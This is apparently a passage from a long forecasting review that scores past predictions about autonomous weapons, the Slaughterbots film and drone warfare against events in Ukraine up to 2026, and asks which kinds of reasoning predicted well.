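The clearest case of small drones hunting civilians is in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. In May 2025 the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone operators had been attacking civilians in and around the city since July 2024, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds. The commission concluded that the attacks were systematic and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended its findings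 to two neighbouring provinces and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven people from their homes.

Human pilots carried out these attacks. They could see through the drones' cameras whom they were following, which is part of the evidence that they acted deliberately. The attacks resemble the film in some ways, with cheap drones chasing individuals through the streets of a city, but they did not require autonomous weapons or a large swarm.

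The long series of killings in Kherson is a problem for one of the campaign's early arguments. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell recalls the Human Rights Watch email that first drew him into the subject in February 2013. It warned that robots would not be restrained by "human compassion, which can provide an important check on the killing of civilians". The pilots' compassion did not prevent the Kherson killings. It may have prevented others, but nobody records the times when a pilot turns away. Russell came to think that the campaign had been wrong to focus on machines hitting civilians by accident, and that the greater danger was people using them to kill civilians on purpose.

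The city of Kherson, which is within range of small drones, has hung nets over more than 23 kilometres of its streets as a defence, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*. By June 2026, anti-drone protection covered more than 207 kilometres of important routes in the wider region, according to UNN's *В Херсонской области оборудовали более 207 км антидроновой защиты на ключевых маршрутах* (2026).

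### An arms race and the loss of human control

The 2015 open letter also predicted that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation), one of the letter's organisers quotes its conclusion that starting such a race was a bad idea and that a ban should prevent it.

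Several powers pushed ahead, so the letter's condition has been met. Whether a global arms race followed depends on what counts as one. Russia and Ukraine have responded to each other's drones with new ones, but armies at war always do this, and nearly all of those drones have pilots. Russell wrote that more than a dozen countries were working on advanced autonomous weapons by 2022. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the United States and China were not in a spending race over military AI, which made up barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He saw a race to work out how to use the technology instead.

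In the same interview, Scharre described how competition could erode human control. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, once asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. An army might feel forced to use such machines even if it distrusted them. Scharre compared this to the stock market, where programs trade too quickly for people to intervene. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but two armies have no equivalent. He thought war might take several decades to reach that speed.

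In Ukraine, the pressure to reduce human control has come more from jamming and a shortage of pilots than from the need for speed. So far its effect is limited. Ukraine has only discussed relaxing its rule on human control, and the best-documented case of software choosing a target is the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found nothing there to suggest that the software could judge whether the target was lawful. Human Rights Watch warned in 2014 that states might field such weapons before the weapons could make that judgement.

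### The treaty talks

The campaign wanted a ban to come first. In December 2017 Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50", and he named Russia as a country that might obstruct one. Russell later said that the Russian ambassador had angrily told him at the film's premiere that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

The review conference of November 2026 largely confirmed Russell's prediction. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Talks on that proposal collapsed partly because Russia opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

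The government experts have until the end of 2028, a year after Russell's ten-year period ends. A treaty could still come from elsewhere. Russell pointed out in 2022 that the UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after a body that worked by consensus had failed to agree on it. In late 2026, however, there was no sign that anyone would finish a ban through the General Assembly within a year.

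A narrower ban might have been easier to agree on. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule would cover the film's drones but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. It would not have protected anyone in Kherson, because people piloted the drones there.

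### The scores

The first table scores the four assumptions. Scharre rejected each one, so his score is whatever the assumption itself does not earn.

| Assumption | Threshold | The assumption | Scharre's rejection | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | 0.75 | Small lethal drones come by the million, but with pilots and mostly for use against soldiers |
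| There are no effective defences | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | 0.75 | Defences stop many drones, but they came late and cost a great deal |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Used in combat | 0.5 | 0.5 | Armed groups mostly adapt shop-bought drones, but the Houthis get advanced weapons from a state |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Used in combat | 0.25 | 0.75 | The largest drone attacks came from a group that governs territory |

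The score for the last assumption depends most on how its wording is read. Hamas launched a large coordinated attack in 2023, but gunmen did most of the killing. Scharre was writing about attacks with drones, so the assumption is scored as a claim about drone attacks.

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2017: small groups will fly drones by hand, but using tens of thousands will require autonomy | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Right about small groups, but armies found enough pilots |
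| Scharre, 2018: attacks by armed groups will become more frequent, larger, more autonomous and eventually swarming | Used in combat | 0.5 | None | More and larger attacks, but little sign of autonomy or swarms |
| Scharre, 2018: armed groups are unlikely to use drones as weapons of mass destruction | Used in combat | 1 so far | None | No attack has come close |
| Open letter, 2015: autonomous weapons will reach the black market and terrorists | Used in combat | 0.25 | None | Armed drones spread widely, but people fly them or set their targets |
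| Open letter, 2015: if a major power pushes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Many countries are developing the weapons, but the fastest competition is in piloted drones |
| Human Rights Watch, 2014: states might field autonomous weapons that lack the judgement lawful killing requires | Demonstrated | 1 | None | The drone in Zaporizhzhia fits, if its software chose the target |
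| Russell, 2017: a ban within ten years is less likely than not | Demonstrated | 1 so far | Not yet due | The talks have not produced a mandate to negotiate one |

Scharre was more accurate about the film, but he had the easier side of the argument, because a prediction that a particular catastrophe won't happen in the next nine years will usually be right. Russell deserves some credit for the forecast about the ban, because it went against his own campaign's hopes.

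### Warnings that are meant to fail

It may seem unfair to give the film's supporters low marks because a massacre has not happened, since they made the film to prevent one. Russell describes an earlier warning that raises the same difficulty. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and an international ban followed. Anyone who scored the scientists' warning only on what happened would mark it wrong.

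Under the scoring rule, that warning would get the benefit of the doubt, because Nixon's decision could plausibly have prevented the outcome. Even that case is not clear-cut, since the Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. No similar decision followed *Slaughterbots*. Governments did not ban the weapons, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is known to have cancelled a plan to build them because of the film.

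A warning can also turn out wrong because people take it seriously and build defences in time. Weaver, a computer security researcher whose company developed low-cost autonomous drones, agreed with Russell that slaughterbots were coming but wanted governments to fund research into cheap defences immediately. Doing so would have made the claim that no defence existed false. Ukraine's road-netting programme began in April 2025, more than seven years after the film and about two years after FPV drones reached the front. It was a response to real attacks, so the film's supporters can't credit it to their warning.

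A low score also doesn't mean that the warning was a mistake. Suppose there was a 10% chance of such massacres within ten years if governments did nothing, and a treaty would have halved it. The warning would have been well worth giving, even though there was a 90% chance of no massacre without a treaty. If Russell had stated the 10%, his Brier score when no massacre happened would be 0.01, close to a perfect 0. He gave odds for the treaty but none for the massacres, so the scores don't show whether he gave a reasonable warning about an unlikely disaster or an exaggerated one.

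## Did drones change the war?

The 2015 open letter repeated the claim that autonomous weapons would be the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. By 2026 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, and some analysts were calling this a revolution. But the letter was about weapons that choose their own targets, and people were still choosing nearly all of the targets in Ukraine.

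### O'Hanlon's forecast to 2040

In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, a Brookings Institution study, O'Hanlon (2018) rated how fast 39 kinds of military technology would improve. Moderate progress meant an improvement of a few per cent over the 20 years, or about 20% at most. High progress meant perhaps 50 to 100%. Progress was revolutionary if it would let armies do important things in battle that they could not attempt before. O'Hanlon also described revolutionary progress as making old weapons, tactics and ways of operating obsolete while making new ones possible.

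O'Hanlon expected computers and robotics to keep advancing fast, with breakthroughs in AI, and thought that swarms "may truly come of age". He expected gradual change in most vehicles and sensors. Transport aircraft, for example, would typically improve by 10 to 25%. He found it easier to foresee inventions than what armies would do with them. He had doubted the "revolution in military affairs" that excited American strategists in the 1990s, but he now wrote of warfare as a whole that "the revolution may really happen this time", and a few lines later that the changes "may or may not add up to a revolution".

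### Counting the casualties

In early 2025, a Ukrainian member of parliament said drones caused about 70% of casualties, a figure that has been widely quoted. Later estimates are a little higher. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force but cause over 80% of enemy casualties. The Kyiv Independent gave a figure of around 80% for small drones in mid-2026, and an Atlantic Council article attributed about three-quarters of a year's Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, June 2026) attributes 75–85% of casualties in the front-line zone to drones. In 2016, Horowitz had expected the drones of the day to have a minimal impact on wars between states.

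These estimates agree well, but they are probably not independent, since nearly all must rely on what the Ukrainian army records. Those records may also overstate drones' share of casualties, because a pilot films most attacks almost to the moment of impact, while a mortar crew often can't see whom its shells have wounded.

If Zagorodnyuk's figures are right, the average member of a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere in the force. That doesn't mean Ukraine could multiply Russian losses by moving everyone into drone units, because the other 80% of the force includes the infantry who keep Russian soldiers away from the pilots.

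Estimates of equipment losses vary more. The 2025 RUSI study found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, but it also estimated that drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2025), an essay for the US Army War College, reports that FPV drones destroy only 10–15% of vehicles. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RUSI counted damage as well as destruction and included all tactical drones, such as those that drop bombs, while Mandle's figure covers only vehicles that FPV drones destroyed. According to the essay, mines or anti-tank missiles have usually stopped a vehicle before an FPV drone hits it.

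The most detailed count covers a single team and comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), by Jajcay, who collected the data while serving in the Donbas. In 43% of flights, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included requests that the team had to turn down for reasons such as weather, faults or jamming. This implies that the team turned down between about 30% and just over half of its requests.

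Another 10% or so of the team's drones hit the target but failed to explode, so more than half of those launched reached their targets. RUSI's estimate implies that only 20–40% do. One team can easily do better than the average, and Jajcay's team often didn't fly when it knew jammers were on.

Jajcay was more troubled that most of his team's flights were against targets that a mortar, or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit. He estimated that fewer than 10% of flights did something only an FPV drone could do. When a mortar disables a vehicle and a drone then burns it out, somebody has to decide which weapon gets the credit, and readers can't tell from the published percentages how that was decided.

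### How drones that usually fail can cause most of the casualties

Ukraine has so many FPV drones that it can waste most of them and still cause most Russian casualties with drones. Official figures allow a rough check. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces had "eliminated or seriously injured" 35,203 Russian soldiers in April 2026, according to Spotmedia's *How Ukraine won the drone war*. If drones caused 80% of those casualties, they caused about 28,200.

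In 2025 the army received an average of 250,000 FPV drones a month. In 2026 it may have received about 740,000 a month, if deliveries grew as fast as the ministry reported. That works out at 9 to 26 FPV drones per casualty. At $500 each, the drones cost $4,400 to $13,000 per casualty, and 89% to 96% of them may have hurt no one.

This calculation is crude because Fedorov has a reason to report high Russian losses, other kinds of drone caused some of the casualties, and pilots aimed many FPV drones at vehicles and buildings. But even if the true number of casualties was half as large, drones could fail more than nine times in ten and still account for the published shares.

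At Jajcay's success rate of 43%, a $500 drone flight costs about $1,160 per hit. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so a crew could fire at least 11 for the same money. A good mortar crew can also hit a target within five minutes of a request, while Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes in the best conditions. He couldn't remember striking any target beyond the range of a mortar. If only 5% of flights do something that no other weapon could, each of those strikes costs $10,000.

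The comparison assumes that the mortar crew has plenty of shells. Ukraine was often short of them, which is partly why it turned to FPV drones. A shell shortage can also raise the drones' share of casualties without drones causing any more of them. Suppose drones cause 700 casualties in a month and all other weapons cause 300, so the drones' share is 70%. If the army then runs low on shells and other weapons cause only 175, the share rises to 80%. The reported increase from about 70% in early 2025 to about 80% in 2026 could have happened this way, or because different people made the estimates.

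Low success rates also matter less when the attacker can choose where to strike. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports on a RUSI study of Ukraine's long-range attack drones. Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, so Ukraine has become better at finding the undefended ones. It favours sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a few drones can set off a much larger disaster.

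### What counts as a revolution

Analysts who accept roughly the same casualty figures still disagree about whether drones have revolutionised warfare. Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024) concludes that drones had transformed the battlefield, but that the change was evolutionary. It gives three reasons: people still piloted most of the drones, few were networked together, and most were too small to have more than local effects. Neither army had gained a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other.

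Mandle reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 using a stricter standard. In Mandle's view, a revolutionary technology should change how wars end, keep its advantage as countermeasures improve, and work without human oversight. By that standard, a remotely piloted drone belongs with the longbow and the repeating rifle, which also put more distance between soldiers and their targets. Mandle cites predictions that both sides would have to discuss peace terms in 2025, probably leading to a costly Russian victory. They are still fighting in December 2026, which weakens the argument that drones had not affected the outcome, though it doesn't prove that drones kept Ukraine in the war.

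Zagorodnyuk thinks the revolution has begun. For him, a revolution requires new technology that leads to new ways of fighting and forces lasting changes in how armies are organised. He doesn't count railways and the telegraph, because they changed supply and command but left the basic logic of battle mostly intact. He thinks drones qualify because armies that keep using the old methods no longer get the results they expect. A revolution doesn't require tanks and artillery to disappear, and he accepts that Ukraine still needs both.

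| Source | What a revolution requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon, 2018 | Old weapons, tactics and approaches become obsolete, and new ones become possible | Possible by 2040 |
| CNAS, 2024 | Truly disruptive change in how armies fight | No |
| Mandle, 2025 | Different strategic outcomes, an advantage that lasts, and little dependence on people | Not without full autonomy |
| Zagorodnyuk, 2026 | New technology and doctrine that force lasting changes in armies | Yes, at an early stage |

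They disagree most sharply about human control. Pettyjohn and Mandle both treat it as a reason to deny that there has been a revolution, while Zagorodnyuk considers it part of what is new. He points out that a long-range drone, unlike a cruise missile, can show its operator what is below and then accept a new target, though critics often call these drones cheap cruise missiles. By early 2026, Russian pilots were flying some long-range drones over live video, much as they fly FPV drones.

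The scoring rule sets a lower threshold, which is that armies had to fight differently or a campaign turned out differently. Piloted drones clearly meet it. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian tank commander Valentyn Bohdanov recalls battles in which tanks traded shots like boxers. He says such fights are now almost impossible and armour won't enter an open field. His own tank stays hidden under netting. In the summer of 2025, Russian drones were keeping Ukrainian forces off important supply roads well behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine temporarily closed parts of one highway to civilians.

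Drones changed the war most clearly at sea. Ukraine's sea drones, along with its anti-ship missiles, helped drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea and break the Russian blockade, so Ukraine could keep exporting grain. Ukraine had no fleet that could have done this.

### Would it happen in another war?

In a podcast from August 2026, summarised in Laird (2026), *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, O'Hanlon said that the war had "revolutionized the close fight". But he attributed this to a front that had hardly moved for years, which let each army cover the same ground with more and more drones until almost nothing larger than a soldier on foot could move safely. He expected something similar in Korea, where both sides have been digging in for decades, but not in a fast-moving war where the defender can't know where to place the drones.

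It is hard to tell how much the static front helped drones succeed and how much drones kept it static. The line had settled by the end of 2022, before FPV drones arrived in large numbers, so they didn't create the stalemate. They may well have prolonged it, since an army can't easily gather tanks for a breakthrough when the enemy can see and attack them from the air.

A War on the Rocks essay that revises some of its writers' earlier views suggests that drones may look so powerful because the armies facing them are bad at manoeuvre. A better-trained force that combined infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft might suffer much less. RUSI's Justin Bronk also warned Western armies not to depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Nobody can test either argument in Ukraine, because neither side has the air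 power that NATO would expect to use in a war.

### Ukraine's recovery in 2026

In 2025 Russia was gaining ground, and many analysts worried about how long Ukraine could keep fighting. Ukraine's position improved in 2026. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report that it retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February, and they attribute this largely to the growth in its drone operations. Drones could now hit supply routes and command posts 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and some roads that Russia had used since 2022 became unusable. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also credits drones of all ranges with changing the war's momentum.

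The advance of 200 square kilometres covered only about 0.03% of Ukraine. Russia gained 141 square kilometres in April and, by Fedorov's count, had about 250 soldiers killed or seriously injured for each square kilometre. In June an Atlantic Council article said Ukraine's advantage would not last indefinitely and reported signs that Russia was already adapting. Horowitz and his co-authors doubted that Ukraine's progress had made a peace settlement more likely.

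There are other explanations for the recovery. In February, the same month as the advance, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones, which would have hurt Russia even if Ukraine's drones had not improved. Russia had also been sending small groups of soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions, and the analyst Rob Lee, cited by Spotmedia, said Ukraine had developed ways to stop them. Lee also credited better use of drones, and the two explanations are hard to separate because drones are one of the main ways of finding and killing these soldiers.

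Within a few months, Ukraine had more drones and better tactics, and Russia had fewer satellite links. Each change probably helped Ukraine, but there was no similar stretch of front where Ukraine benefited from one without the others. People who know the war well can therefore reasonably say that drones reversed Russia's momentum, but they are giving a judgment rather than a measured effect.

### How much autonomy added

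The open letter shouldn't get credit for what pilots did, so the table below lists the main changes and who chose the targets.

| Change | When | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks stopped fighting in the open | By early 2026 | Mostly pilots |
| Most of the Russian fleet left Crimea | Before 2026 | Remote operators |
| Ukraine lost the safe use of some supply roads | Summer 2025 | Mostly Russian pilots |
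| Drones began to attack Russian supply convoys far behind the front | Spring 2026 | Mostly people, with software finishing many attacks |

The timing also limits how much autonomy could have contributed to the casualty share. Drones were already causing about 70% of casualties in early 2025, when terminal guidance was only beginning to spread. Even if software caused the entire rise to about 80% since then, it would account for about 10 percentage points. Its actual contribution is probably smaller, since Ukraine was also buying several times as many drones.

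However, autonomy seems to have mattered most in attacks on supply convoys, which casualty shares measure poorly. Axe thought medium-range drones with AI guidance might prove decisive, although Ukraine makes only tens of thousands of them a year, compared with millions of FPV drones. A pilot is likely to lose contact with a drone 100 kilometres away, so many of these attacks would fail without AI guidance. Horowitz et al. cite the TFL-1, a Ukrainian system that can guide the drone by itself if jamming cuts the link after a person has chosen the target. This is terminal guidance, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

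*How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, Tucker's short documentary from July 2026, credits autonomy, swarming, and air and ground robots with helping Ukraine retake territory. Ukraine used all of them, but the swarms were small and people steered most of the ground robots. Zagorodnyuk, who has more reason than most to stress autonomy, calls its role "growing, but still uneven".

Drone warfare has also created new military specialisms, including FPV pilots, electronic warfare teams and image analysts, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. A revolution of the kind the letter warned about would presumably have reduced the need for such people.

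### The scores

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015: autonomous weapons will be the third revolution in warfare | Changed the course of fighting | 0 so far | None | Piloted drones changed how both armies fight, but weapons that choose their own targets have only just reached combat |
| O'Hanlon, 2018: warfare will change significantly more in 2020–2040 than in 2000–2020 | Changed the course of fighting | 1 | On time | Drones now cause most casualties and keep armour out of the open |
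| O'Hanlon, 2018: most major vehicles and sensors will not change dramatically by 2040 | Used routinely at scale | 1 so far | Not yet due | The armies still rely mostly on familiar types of vehicle |
| O'Hanlon, 2018: armed forces will in some cases let robots decide when to use force | Used in combat | 1 | On time | The drone in Zaporizhzhia fits, if its software chose the target |
| O'Hanlon, 2018: a military revolution may happen by 2040 | Changed the course of fighting | None | None | "May or may not" fits any outcome |

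The letter's score is harsh, and it depends on treating piloted drones as a different technology from autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks they are an early stage of the same revolution could give it 0.5. A higher score would be hard to defend, because the letter compared autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms. Nuclear weapons changed whether great powers dared to fight each other, and nothing in Ukraine has had a comparable effect. But the score could still rise a lot, because the letter set no deadline and gunpowder took centuries to transform warfare.

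O'Hanlon's scores look better than they should. His first forecast was easy to meet because it covered 20 years and compared them with a period in which, by his own account, there had been no broad revolution. His most interesting statement, that the revolution might really happen this time, gets no credit because he hedged it so thoroughly. He was also right about robots and force, but he expected the speed of battle to remove people from the decision. In Ukraine, speed has mattered less than jamming and the shortage of pilots.

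His forecast about vehicles was accurate but could easily have misled an army deciding what to buy. Bohdanov's tank is a T-72, a Soviet design from the early 1970s, and tanks have improved only gradually since 2018. But they have become much less useful in Ukraine because small drones improved so quickly.

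## Which ways of reasoning predicted well

The table below lists all 37 forecasts that have a content score, sorted by the main kind of reasoning behind each. The labels in the last column mean the following:

- Electronics trend: extending the falling prices and rising performance of consumer electronics.
- Prototype: inferring from something that already worked.
- Military need: asking what an army under pressure would have to have.
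- Procurement plan: extrapolating from what armies had decided to develop or buy.
- Worst case: describing how badly things could go.
- Barriers: arguing from obstacles in industry, skill, organisation or politics.

Few forecasters described their method and several mixed two or three, so the labels are judgements, like the scores.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reasoning |
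|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons will be ubiquitous and cheap to mass-produce | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Electronics trend |
| Work and Brimley, 2014 | Low-cost drones will spread and bring back mass | Used routinely at scale | 1 | None | Electronics trend |
| Work and Brimley, 2014 | Increasingly autonomous systems will soon replace remotely piloted ones | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Electronics trend |
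| Hammes, 2014 | Start-ups and other countries will make cheap, smart, deadly drones | Used in combat | 0.75 | None | Electronics trend |
| Hammes, 2016 | Autonomous drones will outrange artillery for much less than a $10,000 fuze | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Electronics trend |
| Hammes, 2016 | 3D printing will soon make autonomous swarms affordable | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Electronics trend |
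| Department of Defense, 2017–2042 roadmap | AI will become compact enough for uncrewed vehicles | Demonstrated | 1 | None | Electronics trend |
| O'Hanlon, 2018 | Warfare will change more in 2020–2040 than in 2000–2020 | Changed the course of fighting | 1 | On time | Electronics trend |
| Hammes, 2016 | Remote-control drones will appear before autonomous ones | Used in combat | 1 | None | Prototype |
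| Open letter, 2015 | Deployment is feasible within years, not decades | Demonstrated | 1 | On time | Prototype |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016 | Current drones will have a minimal impact on wars between states | Changed the course of fighting | 0.75 | None | Prototype |
| Scharre, 2018 | Armed groups' attacks will become more frequent, larger and more autonomous | Used in combat | 0.5 | None | Prototype |
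| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Less autonomous drones are extremely vulnerable through their links | Used routinely at scale | 0.75 | None | Military need |
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Onboard autonomy would get round jamming | Used in combat | 1 | None | Military need |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Ground forces will need highly autonomous weapons | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Military need |
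| General argument, 2010s | Cut links will force weapons to act alone | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Military need |
| Scharre, 2015 | Large numbers of robots will have to cooperate autonomously | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Military need |
| Russell, 2017 | Small groups will fly drones by hand, but tens of thousands will require autonomy | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Military need |
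| O'Hanlon, 2018 | Armed forces will in some cases let robots decide when to use force | Used in combat | 1 | On time | Military need |
| Russia, 2016 | 30% of combat power will be robotic or remotely controlled by 2025 | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | On time | Procurement plan |
| US Army, 2016 | The first uncrewed combat vehicles will still rely heavily on people | Used in combat | 1 | On time | Procurement plan |
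| O'Hanlon, 2018 | Most major vehicles and sensors will not change dramatically by 2040 | Used routinely at scale | 1 so far | Not yet due | Procurement plan |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 (0.75 for Scharre's rejection) | None | Worst case |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | There are no effective defences | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 (0.75 for Scharre's rejection) | None | Worst case |
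| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Used in combat | 0.5 (0.5 for Scharre's rejection) | None | Worst case |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Used in combat | 0.25 (0.75 for Scharre's rejection) | None | Worst case |
| Open letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons will reach the black market and terrorists | Used in combat | 0.25 | None | Worst case |
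| Open letter, 2015 | A global arms race is virtually inevitable if a major power pushes ahead | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Worst case |
| Open letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons will be the third revolution in warfare | Changed the course of fighting | 0 so far | None | Worst case |
| Human Rights Watch, 2014 | States might field autonomous weapons that lack the necessary judgement | Demonstrated | 1 | None | Worst case |
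| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Military drones are too difficult and expensive to spread easily | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Barriers |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Most countries will lack the crews, organisation and links | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Barriers |
| Cummings, 2017 | Letting machines judge whether a specific target qualifies is several years away | Demonstrated | 0.75 | None | Barriers |
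| CNAS, 2015 | Forces without US institutional hurdles are more likely to embrace swarms | Used in combat | 0.75 | None | Barriers |
| Scharre, 2018 | Armed groups are unlikely to use drones as weapons of mass destruction | Used in combat | 1 so far | None | Barriers |
| Russell, 2017 | A ban within ten years is less likely than not | Demonstrated | 1 so far | Not yet due | Barriers |
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years | Demonstrated | 1 | Early | Not stated |

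A forecast's score depended more on how much it claimed than on how the forecaster had reasoned. Seventeen forecasts needed only a demonstration or use in combat to come true, and 13 of those scored at least 0.75. The other 20 predicted routine use or a change in the course of fighting, and only five scored that well. The scoring rule causes part of this gap, because one working system is enough for a demonstration. But *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on many older technology predictions, similarly describes futurists as fairly accurate about what would be feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences.

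The table says very little about timing. Only eight forecasts have any timing verdict, and two of those are not yet due.

### What each kind got right and wrong

People who extended the trend in consumer electronics correctly predicted that drones would become cheap, but they wrongly expected armies to use cheap electronics mainly to build smarter weapons. Russia and Ukraine mostly bought more drones and trained more pilots, because pilots cost less than targeting software. Luu describes a similar mistake by the futurist Patrick Dixon, who correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper and wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

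Hammes's forecast about 3D printing had a weaker basis because it relied on the industry's hope that printers would become 100 times faster. Drones did become cheap, but mainly because Chinese factories were already making the parts. Luu criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil for a similar weakness, extending trends without asking what was driving them. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow at an accelerating rate, when chip engineers already expected trouble.

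Inferring from prototypes worked well for predicting what would come first. Hobbyists were already flying fast drones with goggles when Hammes wrote that remote control would precede autonomy. The method worked less well for predicting how much a weapon would matter. Horowitz and colleagues judged drones mainly by the large, slow ones of 2016. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's prediction of drone warfare had a related problem because it assumed a high-tech army fighting opponents with simpler weapons. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) notes that the war in Ukraine did not fit that prediction at first.

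A prototype also doesn't show when ordinary units will get the weapon. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone developer called "Walrus" said both armies already had the technology for AI weapons, "but currently it's not widely employed". He expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

Forecasters who asked what an army would need were better at identifying problems than solutions. The Defense Science Board was right that enemies would attack radio links, and Scharre was right that steering many robots would take many people. Both expected more autonomy to solve these problems. But controlling drones through fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, and Russia and Ukraine each trained a great many pilots. A forecast that an army will need a particular technology is therefore weak unless the forecaster has looked for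 cheaper alternatives.

None of these forecasters seems to have had a desperate army in mind. The Pentagon's advisers were thinking about a rich one fighting a strong opponent. Asking what a country would do if it ran short of shells and soldiers might have been more useful, since those shortages helped bring in FPV drones and supply robots. O'Hanlon (2018) came close to this idea in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, where he thought he had underrated robotics in 2000 partly because American forces later had "life-or-death reasons to innovate" in the wars after 11 September 2001. Similarly, Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) attributes Ukraine's success partly to its willingness to adapt. But the right question is easier to choose in hindsight, and someone who asked it in 2016 might just have recommended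 building more shell factories.

Procurement plans were a good guide to which large vehicles armies would have, because those vehicles take so long to develop. O'Hanlon notes that the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine, both prominent in 2020, were already in development in 2000. But no 25-year budget had included a $500 quadcopter, and Russia reached its 30% target, on some measures, with drones its planners had not had in mind. Echevarria (2011), in *Anticipating Contemporary War*, quotes the historian Michael Howard's 1974 remark that armed forces are always working on the wrong doctrine, and that what matters is "their capacity to get it right quickly". *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, in The American Conservative, is more critical, calling that plan from 2000 naive and self-indulgent.

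Worst-case forecasts did badly when they required several things to go wrong together. If each of the four assumptions behind *Slaughterbots* had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. Human Rights Watch's 2014 warning required only that a state field a weapon before it was good enough. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. One of the pessimists, Paul Ehrlich, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

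Still, a few quiet years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the standard formula for how risk adds up. If an event has the same independent chance p each year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If a massacre like the film's has a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one in the nine years since the film is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. At 10% a year, it would be 61%. So the lack of a massacre is some evidence against the higher estimate and almost none against the lower one.

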